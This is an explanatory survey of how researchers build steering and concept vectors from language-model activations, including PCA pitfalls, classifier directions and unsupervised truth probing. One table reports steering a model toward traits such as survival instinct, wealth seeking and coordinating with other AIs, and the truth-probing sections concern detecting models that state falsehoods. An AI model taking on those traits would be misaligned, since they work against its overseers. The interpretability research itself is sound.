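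Because of this turning, a vector computed at one layer may be a poor match for another. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) added each vector at the layer it came from. Zeng and colleagues steered several consecutive layers at once, each with its own vector.

The layer can also be chosen by testing. *AutoLexSteer* tried every layer at several strengths on a tenth of the test sentences, which led to layer 11 of 32 in Llama and layer 8 of 28 in Qwen. It then evaluated the best setting on the remaining sentences, because the top score among many settings is partly due to luck. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues instead used the middle layer of every model as a fixed point of comparison, without assuming it was the best.

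### Which tokens to read

A language model of this kind processes text from left to right, so a token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it. Only the last token's activation can reflect the whole text, so it is a natural one to use. In the clue prompts, the last token is also where the model is about to predict the word. In a long passage, the last token may be a full stop, and using its activation assumes that the model still represents the concept there.

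In early layers, little information about a word has passed to later tokens. Wybitul and colleagues, who studied layers from the first onwards, therefore read the activation at the word itself, averaging over its tokens if it had several. Others, such as Hahami and colleagues, average over the whole text. This makes the result less dependent on any one token but includes tokens that have little to do with the concept.

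For some pairs, averaging the activations over all tokens gives the same direction as using only the last token. Suppose each word in "a person is happy" and "a person is sad" is one token. The first three tokens, and everything before them, are the same in both sentences, so their activations are identical and cancel when subtracted. The difference between the four-token averages is therefore a quarter of the difference at the last token, and the two vectors are the same once rescaled to length one.

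If the differing word comes earlier, as in "the happy person is cooking" and "the sad person is cooking", the activations can differ at every token from the second onwards. The average then combines the contrast between the two words with whatever the model has computed from them by the end of the sentence.

### Opposite or absence?

Researchers can contrast a good film review with a bad one or with a plain description that gives no opinion. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation records how positive a text is and the second records whether it expresses an opinion. The good review is at (1, 2), the bad review at (−1, 2) and the description at (0, 0). Subtracting the bad review from the good one gives (2, 0), which contains only positivity. Subtracting the description from the good review gives (1, 2), which mostly reflects the presence of an opinion.

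The second vector is a poor detector of positive sentiment. Its dot product is 5 with the good review, 3 with the bad review and 0 with the description, so it ranks the bad review as more positive than a neutral text. The opposite-based vector ranks all three correctly, but it gives a text with strong mixed feelings, at (0, 2), the same score as a plain description. For concepts without an obvious opposite, such as a mention of the Golden Gate Bridge, inputs that lack the concept may be the only sensible comparison.

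In a 2026 study, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues tested both kinds of comparator in five language models. They wrote one-sentence versions of 24 topics for each of three concepts: sentiment, political stance and depression. They kept the target sentence the same and changed the comparator. They computed the mean difference on some topics and measured how well it matched the difference on others. The table shows the squared cosine between the two differences, which is the share of the second difference's squared length that lies along the direction of the first.

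| Target | Comparator | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive sentiment: "I found the film wonderfully engaging" | Opposite: "I found the film painfully dull" | 24% | 19% |
| | Description: "I watched the film in the evening" | 53% | 11% |
| | No feelings: "I had no strong feelings about the film" | 88% | 17% |
| Depression: "My usual hobbies have lost all their appeal" | Opposite: hobbies bring excitement and delight | 23% | 21% |
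| | Ordinary: hobbies are as interesting as before | 35% | 16% |
| | Denial: hobbies "have not lost their ordinary appeal" | 80% | 29% |
| Left-leaning policy | Opposite: right-leaning policy | 14% | 2% |
| | Description of the debate | 62% | 60% |
| | Undecided | 58% | 59% |

Contrasting a concept with its opposite usually gave the direction that carried over least well. This was true of politics in all five models and of depression in four, while the results for sentiment were mixed. The results also depended on how the concept's absence was expressed. In Llama, replacing a plain description with a statement of having no strong feelings raised the figure for sentiment from 53% to 88%.

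Each direction was tested on new differences made with the same comparator, so the figures measure consistency. A confound can be consistent too, so they don't show that absence isolates the concept better. If the neutral sentences for other topics also contain "I had no strong feelings about", that phrase contributes to every difference. Opposites probably vary more in their wording, since a film is dull but a meal is bland. The study's policy sentences may vary in a similar way, since left- and right-leaning positions on health insurance share little vocabulary with those on other policies.

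The same study compared the two choices for strengthening a concept, using both single directions and filters called conceptors, which keep many directions at once. To build a conceptor, the researchers pool the activations from both sides of the contrast, subtract their average and find the principal components. They then multiply the part of an activation along each component by r / (r + λ), where r is the variance along that component and λ is a constant. This leaves components with variance far above λ almost unchanged and nearly removes those with variance far below it.

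If C is this filter and c is the midpoint between the two groups, amplification replaces an activation h with

h + t·C(h − c)

where t sets the strength. Adding a fixed vector shifts every text the same way, but this method moves a text further in the direction in which it already differs from the midpoint. It should therefore make good reviews more positive and bad ones more negative.

Whether this works for both depends on the comparator. In the two-number example, the midpoint between the good and bad reviews is (0, 2). The bad review is at (−1, 0) relative to that midpoint, so amplification pushes it further left. With the plain description as the comparator instead, the midpoint between it and the good review is (0.5, 1), and the bad review is at (−1.5, 1) relative to that midpoint. The dot product of (−1.5, 1) with the absence-based direction, (1, 2), is 0.5, so amplification along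 this direction would make the bad review slightly more positive.

This difference showed up when the researchers edited activations and used a classifier to score how strongly each text expressed its own side. With 20 directions, the conceptors fitted to opposites strengthened both sides in all 30 conditions, while those fitted to presence and absence did so in 7. The classifier had learned to separate the two opposites, which may have favoured the conceptors fitted to opposites, but the result fits the geometry above.

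Opposites are therefore the better choice for amplifying either end of a scale, even though their directions carried over less well to new topics. Keeping more directions can partly make up for this. A filter with ten directions captured more of the new differences than a single direction in 44 of 45 comparisons. The exception was sentiment contrasted with its opposite in OLMo, and it reversed when the researchers read the last token instead of averaging over all tokens. In Llama, the gain from using ten directions for depression was 44 percentage points when it was contrasted with its opposite, but only 4 when it was contrasted with a denial.

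The researchers also had the models write text, but this test did not compare opposites with absences. A judge compared each steered response with an unsteered one to see which expressed the target more strongly. Conceptor filters won 47% of these comparisons, adding a mean difference won 13%, and asking for the concept in a prompt won 74%.

### Subtracting an average over other words or texts

Some concepts, such as fantasy stories, have neither a clear opposite nor a convenient neutral version. For these, Jorgensen and colleagues proposed mean-centring in 2023. It averages the activations of texts with the desired property and subtracts the average activation over a broad collection of other text. As with the vector for "Jupiter", this removes only what nearly all text has in common, so a vector for fantasy might also represent storytelling in general.

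Balasubramanian and Feizi centre their whole database by subtracting the average of its 26 million activations from each one, because otherwise a search for similar activations returns generic matches. Their system can then use a list of zeros as the comparator, since zero now represents the average text. If the chosen activations had average p before centring and the database had average m, the result is (p − m) − 0 = p − m. When the comparator is a real group of texts with average q, centring doesn't change the result, because (p − m) − (q − m) = p − q.

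Subtracting an average over related concepts is more selective. Researchers who built vectors for 171 emotions subtracted the average over all of them, which cancels what emotional stories share. If the average covered only joy and sadness, joy minus the average would be half of joy minus sadness, so the method would reduce to subtracting the opposite. As more emotions are included, the average becomes less like sadness and more like a typical emotion.

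Studies of introspection in language models use a similar method for single words. They add a concept's vector to a model's activations and test whether the model detects anything unusual. To make the vector for a word, Lindsey (2025) prompts the model with "Tell me about" followed by the word, takes the activation at the last token before the reply, and subtracts the average activation at that position for 100 other words. The rest of the prompt is the same for every word, so its contribution largely cancels. The resulting vector includes everything that sets the word apart from the others, such as its frequency, its number of tokens and whether it is a name.

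Hahami and colleagues used this approach with 50 baseline words for concrete nouns such as "dust" and "trumpets". For abstract concepts such as betrayal, they subtracted the average of 20 contrasting sentences from the average of 20 sentences that express the concept. Any difference between their concrete and abstract concepts could therefore arise partly because they subtracted something different in each case.

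One objection to these vectors is that they depend on the baseline words as well as the target word. If a(w) is the activation for the word w and m(B) is the average activation over a baseline set B, the concept vector is a(w) − m(B). Switching to another baseline set, B′, adds the same vector, m(B) − m(B′), to every concept vector in the study.

How much this matters depends on how the sets differ. If two sets of 100 words are drawn at random from the same vocabulary, each set's average is off from the true centre by about a tenth of the typical distance between a word and that centre. Subtracting each average from the activation for a typical target word gives two vectors with a cosine of about 0.99, or about 0.98 with sets of 50 words, so the choice between the sets hardly matters.

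A larger baseline set doesn't help if its words are of a different kind from the targets. Subtracting an average over animals from the vector for "dog" removes most of what makes it an animal and leaves what distinguishes it from cats and horses, whereas subtracting an average over tools would leave the animal part in. If all the baseline words are concrete and all the targets are abstract, every target vector will contain abstractness, and the targets will look more alike than they are.

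For introspection, the obvious check is to repeat the experiment with a different kind of baseline and see whether the model's reports change. If they stay the same, that is better evidence that the model is responding to the target word. Researchers also need to rule out effects unrelated to any particular concept. When Hahami and colleagues injected vectors into Llama 3.1 8B, the model became more likely to say it had noticed a thought. But it also became more likely, by almost exactly the same amount, to answer yes when asked whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment.

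## Combining many differences into one direction

A few hundred contrast pairs give a few hundred difference vectors, but researchers usually want a single direction. Averaging the vectors is the obvious method, but researchers also use principal components, classifier weights and corrected averages. These methods can give nearly perpendicular directions on the same activations.

In the table, μ₊ and μ₋ are the average activations with and without the concept, and dᵢ is the difference for pair i. K is the covariance of the activations after subtracting each group's average, so it describes variation within the groups.

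| Method | Result | Needs |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | m = μ₊ − μ₋ | Labels |
| Average of length-normalised differences (SAND) | (1/n) Σ dᵢ / ‖dᵢ‖ | Labelled pairs |
| Top component of the differences | The unit vector along which the dᵢ vary most | Pairs |
| Top component of the activations | The unit vector along which the activations vary most | Neither |
| Classifier weights | The w for which w·h + b best predicts the label | Labels |
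| Covariance-corrected mean difference (linear discriminant analysis) | K⁻¹m | Labels |

Only the mean difference has a natural length, since adding it to every activation without the concept moves that group's average exactly onto the average of the group with the concept. Principal components have no natural sign either, because the variance along a line is the same in both directions, so researchers need labels to decide which direction represents more of the concept.

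### Giving every pair the same weight

A long difference influences the mean more than a short one. Suppose two pairs of texts each give the difference (1, 2), which is the concept's direction, and a third pair gives (10, 0) because its texts also differ in topic. The mean difference is (4, 1.33), which is 45 degrees from the concept's direction. If we scale each difference to length one before averaging, the angle falls to 20 degrees.

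Nguyen and Leng call this method SAND, for "sum of activation-based normalised differences". They derive it by assuming that the scaled differences scatter around the concept direction according to a von Mises–Fisher distribution, roughly a bell curve for directions. The probability density of a unit vector x is proportional to exp(κ μ·x), where μ is the central direction and κ measures how tightly the vectors cluster around it. Multiplying the densities of n vectors gives exp(κ μ·(x₁ + … + xₙ)), apart from a constant. This product is largest when μ points along the sum, so the sum gives the maximum likelihood estimate of the direction.

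Scaling every difference to the same length can also make the combined direction worse. If a pair barely expresses the concept, its difference is short and mostly noise, but scaling gives it as much influence as a clear example.

In Llama 2 models, SAND and the mean difference gave very similar directions for truthfulness and utility (how pleasant a situation is), especially from the middle layers on. Nguyen and Leng suggest that this is because activations lie in a narrow cone. A simpler condition would be enough. If all the differences have about the same length, dividing each one by its length barely changes the direction of their average. A second version of SAND measures length after multiplying by a matrix built from the model's vocabulary vectors, but this only changes how much each difference counts, and the resulting directions were similar too. SAND scored one to two points higher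 than PCA on a truthfulness benchmark, but that comparison didn't include the mean difference, so it doesn't show that dividing by length helps.

### Why principal components can miss the concept

PCA looks for variation, but a perfectly consistent concept doesn't vary from pair to pair. Suppose each difference is

dᵢ = v + aᵢu

where v is the concept direction, u is some other direction in which the pairs differ, and the numbers aᵢ average zero. Standard PCA begins by centring, which means subtracting the average of the vectors. Here the average is v, so centring leaves aᵢu, and the top component is u. The concept has disappeared, however large it was.

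Without centring, PCA finds the direction along which the squared projections are largest. To find it, we average the matrices dᵢdᵢᵀ:

(1/n) Σ dᵢdᵢᵀ = vvᵀ + s²uuᵀ

Here s² is the variance of the aᵢ, and the cross terms vanish because the aᵢ average to zero. If u is perpendicular to v, the average squared projection is ‖v‖² along v and s²‖u‖² along u. So the top component is v only if ‖v‖² > s²‖u‖². If u is not perpendicular to v, the top component is generally a mixture of the two.

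Suppose four differences are (3, 2), (3, 2), (3, −2) and (3, −2). Their average is (3, 0). After centring, only the second coordinate varies, so PCA returns (0, 1). Without centring, the averages of the squared coordinates are 9 and 4, so PCA returns (1, 0), the concept direction. If the second coordinate were ±4 instead of ±2, these averages would be 9 and 16, and PCA would miss the concept direction even without centring.

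Randomly flipping the sign of each difference prevents centring from deleting the concept. With about half the signs reversed, the average is close to zero, so centring removes almost nothing. The flips don't change the matrix above, because (−d)(−d)ᵀ = ddᵀ. In the example, reversing the second and fourth differences gives (3, 2), (−3, −2), (3, −2) and (−3, 2). Their average is zero and their variances along the two axes are 9 and 4, so ordinary PCA now returns (1, 0). Apart from sampling error, random flips give the same result as PCA without centring. As before, v must outweigh u.

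The sign flips are part of the original method from *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023), which popularised PCA on activation differences for language models. For behaviours such as lying, its formula multiplies the i-th difference by (−1)ⁱ, which reverses every second difference. The appendix describes scaling each difference to length one, shuffling the pairs before subtracting, and using labels to set the sign of the result. The paper reports that shuffling increased the variance captured by PCA. If the shuffling swaps the two members of some pairs, the derivation explains this increase, because the concept then contributes to the variance instead of to the average that PCA discards.

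This makes the preparation of the data as important as the PCA step. An adapted version of the original code, in panda-guard's *Source code for panda_guard.role.defenses.repe_utils.rep_readers* (2024), subtracts the mean before running PCA and uses the labels only afterwards, to choose the sign. Such code works as intended if the differences have mixed signs, but if every difference is computed as positive minus negative, it discards the mean difference.

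A user found an extreme case in Vogel's *repeng* (2024), a library for making steering vectors that reuses some of the original code. As *Two bugs in repeng* (2026) describes, the user kept the positive prompt fixed at "Tell me about oceans." and varied the negative prompt over a list of other words. If p is the fixed activation and qᵢ are the others, with average q̄, then

(p − qᵢ) − (p − q̄) = −(qᵢ − q̄)

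The left side is a centred difference in which p cancels out, so the library would return the same direction for "oceans" as for any other word with the same baseline list. Consistent with this, the result at every layer had an absolute cosine of 1.000 with the top component of the negative prompts alone. Directions computed from two halves of the data had cosines of about 0.1 to 0.4 with each other, compared with about 0.98 for the mean difference.

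Random sign flips would probably have fixed this vector. For a typical word, the squared length of p − q̄ is about the total variance of the baseline words, and their top component accounts for only part of that variance. The bug report covers only a fixed positive prompt, but centring removes the average from any set of differences all taken in the same direction.

Such code can still appear to work if the pairs express the concept to different degrees. If dᵢ = aᵢv and the aᵢ average 1, centring leaves (aᵢ − 1)v, which still lies along v. Another library, IBM's *Activation Steering* (2024), also had a bug labelled "PCA_centering", which was fixed in July 2025. A month later, its default became a pairwise form of PCA that gives results closer to those in its paper.

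Because of the second repeng bug, the same inputs gave a different vector on each run. The PCA routine switched to a randomised approximation for vectors as long as those in language models, and it did so without a fixed seed. For weak or abstract concepts, the cosine similarity between vectors from different runs fell to between 0.52 and 0.90.

Applying PCA to the activations themselves is riskier, because they still contain the background variation. With two groups of equal size, the covariance of all the activations is K + ¼mmᵀ. If the concept is perpendicular to the main background variation, it becomes the top component only when ¼‖m‖² exceeds the largest variance in K. The six activations in the earlier three-topic example don't meet this condition, and their top component lies 82 degrees from the concept.

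Pairing texts at random doesn't help. The difference between two independently chosen activations has twice the covariance of a single one, so the top component is the same. Zou and colleagues still report good results with random, unlabelled pairs. This may be because they prompt the model about the concept directly, with wording such as "Consider the amount of truthfulness in the following answer". Such wording probably makes the concept a larger share of the variation at the last token.

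### Why the best classifier is not the concept direction

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) describes a case where a classifier finds the wrong direction even with unlimited, unconfounded data. The activations of true and false statements differ by a fixed truth vector, but they also vary along a second direction that is unrelated to whether a statement is true and not perpendicular to the truth vector. Logistic regression, a standard way of training a linear classifier, turns away from the truth vector to reduce the second feature's interference with its scores. The mean difference still points along the truth vector, because the second feature has the same average for true and false statements.

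Suppose the mean difference and the covariance within each group are

m = (2, 0)

K = [[1.1, 1], [1, 1.1]]

The two coordinates tend to rise and fall together. Linear discriminant analysis corrects for this by multiplying m by the inverse of K:

K⁻¹m = (1/0.21) × (2.2, −2) ≈ (10.5, −9.5)

This points along (1.1, −1), about 42 degrees from the mean difference. The second coordinate contains no information about truth on its own, but it helps predict the background part of the first. The negative weight subtracts that part.

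The corrected direction is a much better classifier. If both groups are normally distributed, a threshold halfway between their averages classifies 83% of cases correctly along the mean difference and 99% along the corrected direction. Marks and Tegmark prove that, with unlimited data and equal covariances, logistic regression finds the same direction as linear discriminant analysis.

The corrected direction is a worse estimate of what the concept adds. Suppose we scale it so that adding it to the average false statement gives the same classifier score as the average true statement. The resulting vector is about (1.1, −1), but truth adds 2 to the first coordinate and doesn't change the second.

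Researchers who analyse brain scans had already distinguished between filters, which are weights for extracting a signal, and patterns, which show how the signal appears in the measurements. Pahde and colleagues applied the distinction to concept activation vectors. A filter comes from predicting the label from the activation. A pattern comes from predicting each coordinate of the activation from the label:

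pattern = Cov(h, t) / Var(t)

If the label t is +1 for inputs with the concept and −1 for inputs without it, this equals half the mean difference, so it has the same direction. This is why the mean difference matched the true concept direction better than the classifier's weights did in the image experiments.

For linear discriminant analysis, multiplying the filter by K turns it back into a pattern. In the example, K(1.1, −1) = (0.21, 0), which again points along the mean difference. A researcher who has already trained such a classifier can therefore recover the concept direction from it, if K is well estimated.

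Estimating K is difficult in a language model. If activations have 4,096 coordinates and there are only a few hundred texts, K has no inverse. A common remedy is to add a constant λ to the variance of every coordinate:

(K + λI)⁻¹m

Here I is the identity matrix. With a very large λ, the result points along the mean difference, and as λ shrinks, it turns towards the filter. The length of training has a similar effect. Im and Li show that when a classifier starts near zero, its first training step moves it roughly along the mean difference, and later steps can turn it away. Two classifiers trained on the same data can therefore differ because of their settings alone.

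Marks and Tegmark also compared the directions by intervening in Llama 2. The prompts contained statements about Spanish words, each labelled true or false, and ended with a statement for the model to label. They added a truth vector to the activations of false statements, or subtracted it from those of true ones. On their scale, 0 means the intervention had no effect, and 1 means the model labelled a false statement true as confidently as it would a true one, or the reverse.

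With vectors derived from statements about cities, the mean difference scored 0.77 for making false statements seem true in the 13-billion-parameter model, while logistic regression scored 0.13. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the mean difference scored 0.58 and logistic regression 0.55. The mean difference had the larger effect in 7 of 8 conditions, although both probes classified the Spanish statements about equally well.

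Some of this advantage may come from the vectors' different lengths. The researchers scaled each classifier's vector so that adding it to the average false statement gave the same classifier score as the average true statement. The scaled vector is the projection of the mean difference onto the classifier's direction, so it can't be longer than the mean difference. In the two-coordinate example, its length is 1.48, compared with 2 for the mean difference.

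A large effect also doesn't prove that the vector represents truth. The researchers computed another vector as the mean difference between nonfactual texts with likely endings and those with unlikely endings. In the smaller model, this vector scored 0.70 for making false statements seem true, almost as high as the vector from the city statements.

### Which direction changes behaviour most?

Im and Li proved that the mean difference is the best single shift in terms of squared distance. They also tested whether it steers best, using Llama 2 7B Chat, an older and fairly small model. They took contrast pairs for seven behaviours, computed a vector with each method and added each vector at layer 13. They chose each vector's multiplier, between 0.5 and 3, using a separate set of questions.

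The first two columns of numbers show the average probability, in percent, that the steered model gave to the answer expressing the behaviour. The next two show how that probability changed on questions where the unsteered model already preferred that answer. The last two show the difference in GPT-4's rating of the behaviour, on a scale of 1 to 10, between adding and subtracting the vector on open-ended questions.

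| Behaviour | All questions: mean difference | All questions: classifier | Already preferred: mean difference | Already preferred: classifier | Open-ended: mean difference | Open-ended: classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 69 | 42 | −9 | +9 | 0.22 | −0.10 |
| Accepting correction | 86 | 79 | −44 | +11 | 2.28 | 7.58 |
| One-boxing (a choice in a decision puzzle) | 65 | 54 | −7 | +12 | 2.66 | 0.09 |
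| Refusal | 88 | 79 | −34 | +3 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Self-awareness | 65 | 40 | −21 | +1 | 0.76 | 0.00 |
| Survival instinct | 62 | 43 | −53 | +7 | 0.89 | 1.46 |
| Wealth seeking | 64 | 56 | −24 | +10 | 0.44 | 2.52 |

Across all the multiple-choice questions combined, the mean difference performed best for every behaviour. The same was true when the researchers subtracted the vectors to suppress the behaviours. Im and Li take this as support for their theorem.

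The PCA vectors did poorly. Adding the vector from PCA on the differences gave results within half a point of adding the one from PCA on the activations, for every behaviour. For refusal, adding the PCA vector of the differences gave a probability of 64% and subtracting it gave 63%, so its sign hardly mattered. Adding the mean difference gave 88%, and subtracting it gave 23%.

This is probably not a fair test of PCA with mixed signs, because the formula in Im and Li's paper has no sign flips. They also remark that PCA has no defined answer when all the differences are identical, which is true only after centring. With random signs, identical differences become copies of +v and −v, and PCA recovers v's direction exactly. Still, another comparison also favours the mean difference. According to Nguyen and Leng, it did best when Zou and colleagues compared methods for utility, both when they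 added the direction and when they removed it.

The open-ended results are less favourable to the mean difference. It did better than the classifier on four of the seven behaviours, but the classifier's leads on the other three were mostly larger. Averaged over all seven, the classifier changed the rating by 1.65 points and the mean difference by 1.09.

The theorem concerns distances between activations, so it doesn't predict any of these results. Suppose a behaviour depends only on the sum of two coordinates, and the mean difference is (2, 0). Adding (1, 1) also raises the sum by 2, so it produces the same behaviour with a shorter vector, even though the mean difference matches the positive activations better. The theorem also specifies the vector's length, which the researchers changed whenever they chose a multiplier other than 1.

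It also covers only activations that don't yet express the behaviour. When the model already preferred the right answer, the mean difference made that answer less likely for all seven behaviours, by as much as 53 points. If the behaviour simply increased along the vector, these answers should have become even more likely.

Suppose instead that we want to move the negative activations onto their partners but leave the positive ones where they are. If a share r of the activations are negative, we should minimise

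r‖v − m‖² + (1 − r)‖v‖²

The squared distance is smallest at v = r·m. With equal numbers of positive and negative cases, the best vector is half the mean difference, so minimizing squared distance gives a smaller shift when the positive cases are included. Im and Li found that the classifier's vector for accepting correction had a similar direction to the mean difference but was much shorter. This may be partly why the classifier's vector did no harm in these cases. The experiment therefore compares lengths as well as directions, even though the researchers tuned the multipliers.

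### Finding differences that recur without labels

All these methods require the researcher to choose a concept, or at least inputs in which it varies. In *The Deleuzian Representation Hypothesis*, Cornet, Besançon and Le Borgne (2025) instead subtract arbitrary, unlabelled samples from one another and look for differences that recur. The difference between two random film reviews contains everything that distinguishes them, including tone, length and subject. But if many pairs contrast praise with criticism, similar differences should recur.

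Averaging the differences can't find concept directions here because the researchers use each sample once on each side of a subtraction, so every activation cancels and the differences sum to zero. They instead group similar differences with k-means, which repeatedly assigns each vector to the nearest of k centres and moves each centre to the average of its group. Each final centre becomes a candidate concept direction.

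The method weights each difference inversely to the skewness of the values obtained by projecting all the samples onto it. Skewness is high when most of the values are near zero and a few are very large. Without this weighting, differences with high skewness would dominate the clustering and produce many near-copies of the same direction. The method also reverses differences with negative skewness, so that two opposite vectors count as the same direction.

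Cornet and colleagues use linear discriminant analysis to justify using raw differences. The analysis gives the direction K⁻¹m, where m is the difference between the group means and K is the covariance matrix within the groups. If the variation within each group is equally large in every direction, K is a multiple of the identity matrix, so K⁻¹m points the same way as m. Activations usually don't vary this evenly, but a version of the method without this assumption gave no better results.

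They compared their method mainly with sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rebuild each activation from a few vectors in a large learned dictionary. For each labelled attribute, such as the artist of a painting, they tested how well any single direction could predict it. The tests used fairly small models of text, images and audio, and their method did best among the unsupervised methods on 13 of 20 tasks. Linear discriminant analysis, which uses labels, still did better on all eight image tasks.

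The test picks the best of 6,144 directions for each attribute after the fact, so it shows that the set contains a useful direction. A researcher without labels would still have to inspect examples to work out what each direction represents. The random pairing doesn't keep topic or wording constant, so a recurring difference may combine several properties that often occur together in the data.

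## Finding truth directions with labelled and unlabelled pairs

Language models sometimes write false statements even when a classifier can recover the correct answer from their activations. A direction that separates true statements from false ones could help catch these cases, which is one reason researchers have studied truth more closely than most other concepts. Truth is also a hard test for contrasting inputs, because true statements tend to be familiar, plausible and widely believed, and a direction for any of these properties can be mistaken for a direction for truth.

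### Searching without labels

People can label a statement as true or false only if they know which it is. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) therefore looked for a truth direction without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search, relies on the fact that the answer to a clear question can't be both yes and no.

The method writes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" twice, ending once with "Yes" and once with "No". One version is true and the other false, but neither is labelled. Because the versions also end in different words, averaging the differences between their activations would mostly give a direction separating "Yes" from "No". To remove the effect of the added word, the researchers subtract the average activation of all the yes versions from the activation of each one, and do the same for the no versions.

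Suppose truth adds v to an activation and falsehood subtracts it. For question i, let tᵢ be 1 if the correct answer is yes and −1 if it is no. The two activations are then

yes version: bᵢ + y + tᵢv

no version: bᵢ + n − tᵢv

Here bᵢ is the background, and y and n are the contributions of the added words. If half the questions have the answer yes, the tᵢv terms average to zero, so subtracting each side's average removes y and n but leaves tᵢv. The difference between the two normalised versions is 2tᵢv, and the sign of tᵢ gives the answer. If the correct answer were yes every time, the average would include v, and subtracting it would remove tᵢv along with the added word's contribution. Burns and colleagues avoided this by balancing the answers.

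They then trained a linear probe to turn each normalised activation into a probability that the statement is true. If p⁺ is the probability for the yes version and p⁻ the one for the no version, training minimises the average over all questions of

L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by always outputting 0.5, so the second term penalises pairs in which neither probability is close to zero. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, two probabilities of 0.5 give 0.25, and two zeros give 1.

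The loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues used whichever choice gave the higher accuracy on the test data, so the evaluation relied on labels even though the search for the direction didn't.

Across five models and ten datasets, contrast-consistent search answered 71.2% of questions correctly. The models' own answers, adjusted so that both options came up equally often, were right 67.2% of the time. Logistic regression trained with labels reached 83.7%. In one model, UnifiedQA, the researchers put wrongly answered questions at the start of each prompt. The accuracy of the model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of contrast-consistent search rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. Correctly answered questions had a similar effect, so the drop may have come from the unusual prompt rather than from the model imitating errors that its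 activations don't reflect.

### Why PCA does almost as well

Burns and colleagues also ran PCA on the normalised differences and classified each question by the sign of the top component. This simpler method averaged 70.1% accuracy, only 1.1 points below contrast-consistent search. Emmons took such results to suggest that much of the performance comes from the contrast pairs and that the consistency loss may not matter much, as Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) recount in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*.

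The two methods are more alike than they appear. Let X be the score of a yes version along some direction, and Y the score of the matching no version. Normalisation gives both an average of zero, so the variance of the difference is

Var(X − Y) = E[X²] + E[Y²] − 2E[XY]

where E is the average over questions. The first two terms are large when the scores are far from zero, which corresponds to confidence. The last term adds to the variance when X and Y have opposite signs, which corresponds to consistency. Scores of 1 and −1 contribute 1 + 1 + 2 = 4, while scores of 1 and 1 contribute nothing. When PCA picks the direction with the most variance, it therefore favours the same two properties as the loss.

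PCA also avoids the problem described earlier, where centring deletes a concept because every difference points the same way. Here the differences are 2tᵢv, with mixed signs because some answers are yes and others are no.

### Distractors

Farquhar and colleagues proved that a probe can be confident and consistent by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions, not just truth. For example, a probe could output p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for film reviews that mention a dog, and p⁺ = 0 and p⁻ = 1 for all others. Both terms of the loss would then be exactly zero, although the probe detects only whether a review mentions a dog.

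The theorem shows that such a probe exists, but not that it can be linear or that training would find it. The researchers therefore tested the method by planting distractors in a dataset of film reviews. Each prompt ended with the label "positive" or "negative", and they added "Banana" after the label in a random half of the pairs and "Shed" in the other half. In Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, PCA and another clustering method then sorted the reviews by the added word, and their accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%, which is chance. The results of contrast-consistent search varied across 50 runs, but many runs detected the added word perfectly.

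This result may seem odd, because both members of a pair end in the same random word and subtraction should cancel it. It does cancel the word's own contribution. But if the label affects the activation differently before "Banana" than before "Shed", that interaction survives. After normalisation, the difference for pair i is

dᵢ = 2tᵢv + 2sᵢw

where sᵢ is 1 for "Banana" and −1 for "Shed", and w is the vector for the interaction. If v and w are perpendicular, the top component points along whichever is longer. The planted word won because w was longer than v, although the sentiment was still in the activations.

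A more realistic distractor was a character's opinion. When the prompt included "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" at random, the unlabelled methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the direction may only record whether the label repeats the word Alice used, rather than represent her opinion. An instruction-tuned model, T5-FLAN-XXL, gave a similarly clear result only when Alice stated her view several times.

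In another test, the task was to classify texts by topic, and Alice never gave an opinion on the text to be classified. The examples in the prompt showed her always answering wrongly about companies because she dislikes capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half the runs of contrast-consistent search predicted the wrong answer that Alice would give, while PCA still mostly found the right one. This experiment is less artificial than the one with random words, and its results are less one-sided.

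Burns had already suggested a reply to this kind of objection. If a model has only a few truth-like features, researchers can list them and pick out the one that represents its knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that there are only a few. Tracking the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people helps a model predict internet text, and each set of beliefs may be as consistent as the truth. Neither side counted the features, so the disagreement remains open.

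Another response is to change the normalisation. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) groups similar pairs and normalises within each group, because the most prominent feature left after the usual normalisation may not be knowledge. If the "Banana" pairs and the "Shed" pairs fall into separate groups, subtracting each group's averages also removes w. This should work for distractors that are easy to group by, but probably not for a character's unstated beliefs.

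Labels solve the problem more directly. Logistic regression with labels worked well in all of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, so the unlabelled methods failed because nothing in them favoured truth over a more prominent feature. But accurate labels are hard to obtain for questions that people can't answer, which is the problem that motivated Burns and colleagues.

### Labelled statements and the word "not"

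In 2023, Marks and Tegmark returned to labelled data, using simple statements that were clearly true or false. Each dataset followed one template, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]" or "The Spanish word '[word]' means '[English word]'". Some compared numbers, and others joined two statements with "and" or "or". The researchers also varied the form by writing versions with "not" and by matching "larger than" with "smaller than".

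The researchers first looked for where Llama 2 models represent whether a statement is true. They took a prompt containing a false statement, "The city of Chicago is in Canada", and a matching prompt with Toronto in place of Chicago. They then replaced one activation at a time in the false prompt with the corresponding activation from the true one, and measured how far the model's answer moved towards "TRUE". The activations that mattered were at the city's name, the end of the statement, and the end of the prompt. The researchers computed their truth directions at the full stop that ends the statement.

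The directions transferred well in the two larger models, which have 13 and 70 billion parameters. Probes trained on both kinds of number comparison classified more than 95% of the Spanish translations correctly. The two topics share hardly any vocabulary, so a confound tied to particular words probably doesn't explain this.

A more serious possibility is that a direction that seems to track truth might instead track how plausible the text is. Among the plain statements about cities, truth had a correlation of 0.85 with the log probability that the 70-billion-parameter model gave the text, so a detector of likely text would look like a good detector of truth. Among the negated statements, the correlation was −0.63. For example, after "The city of Paris is not in", the model's most likely country is France, which makes the sentence false. For the Spanish translations, the correlations were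 0.95 for plain statements and −0.89 for negated ones.

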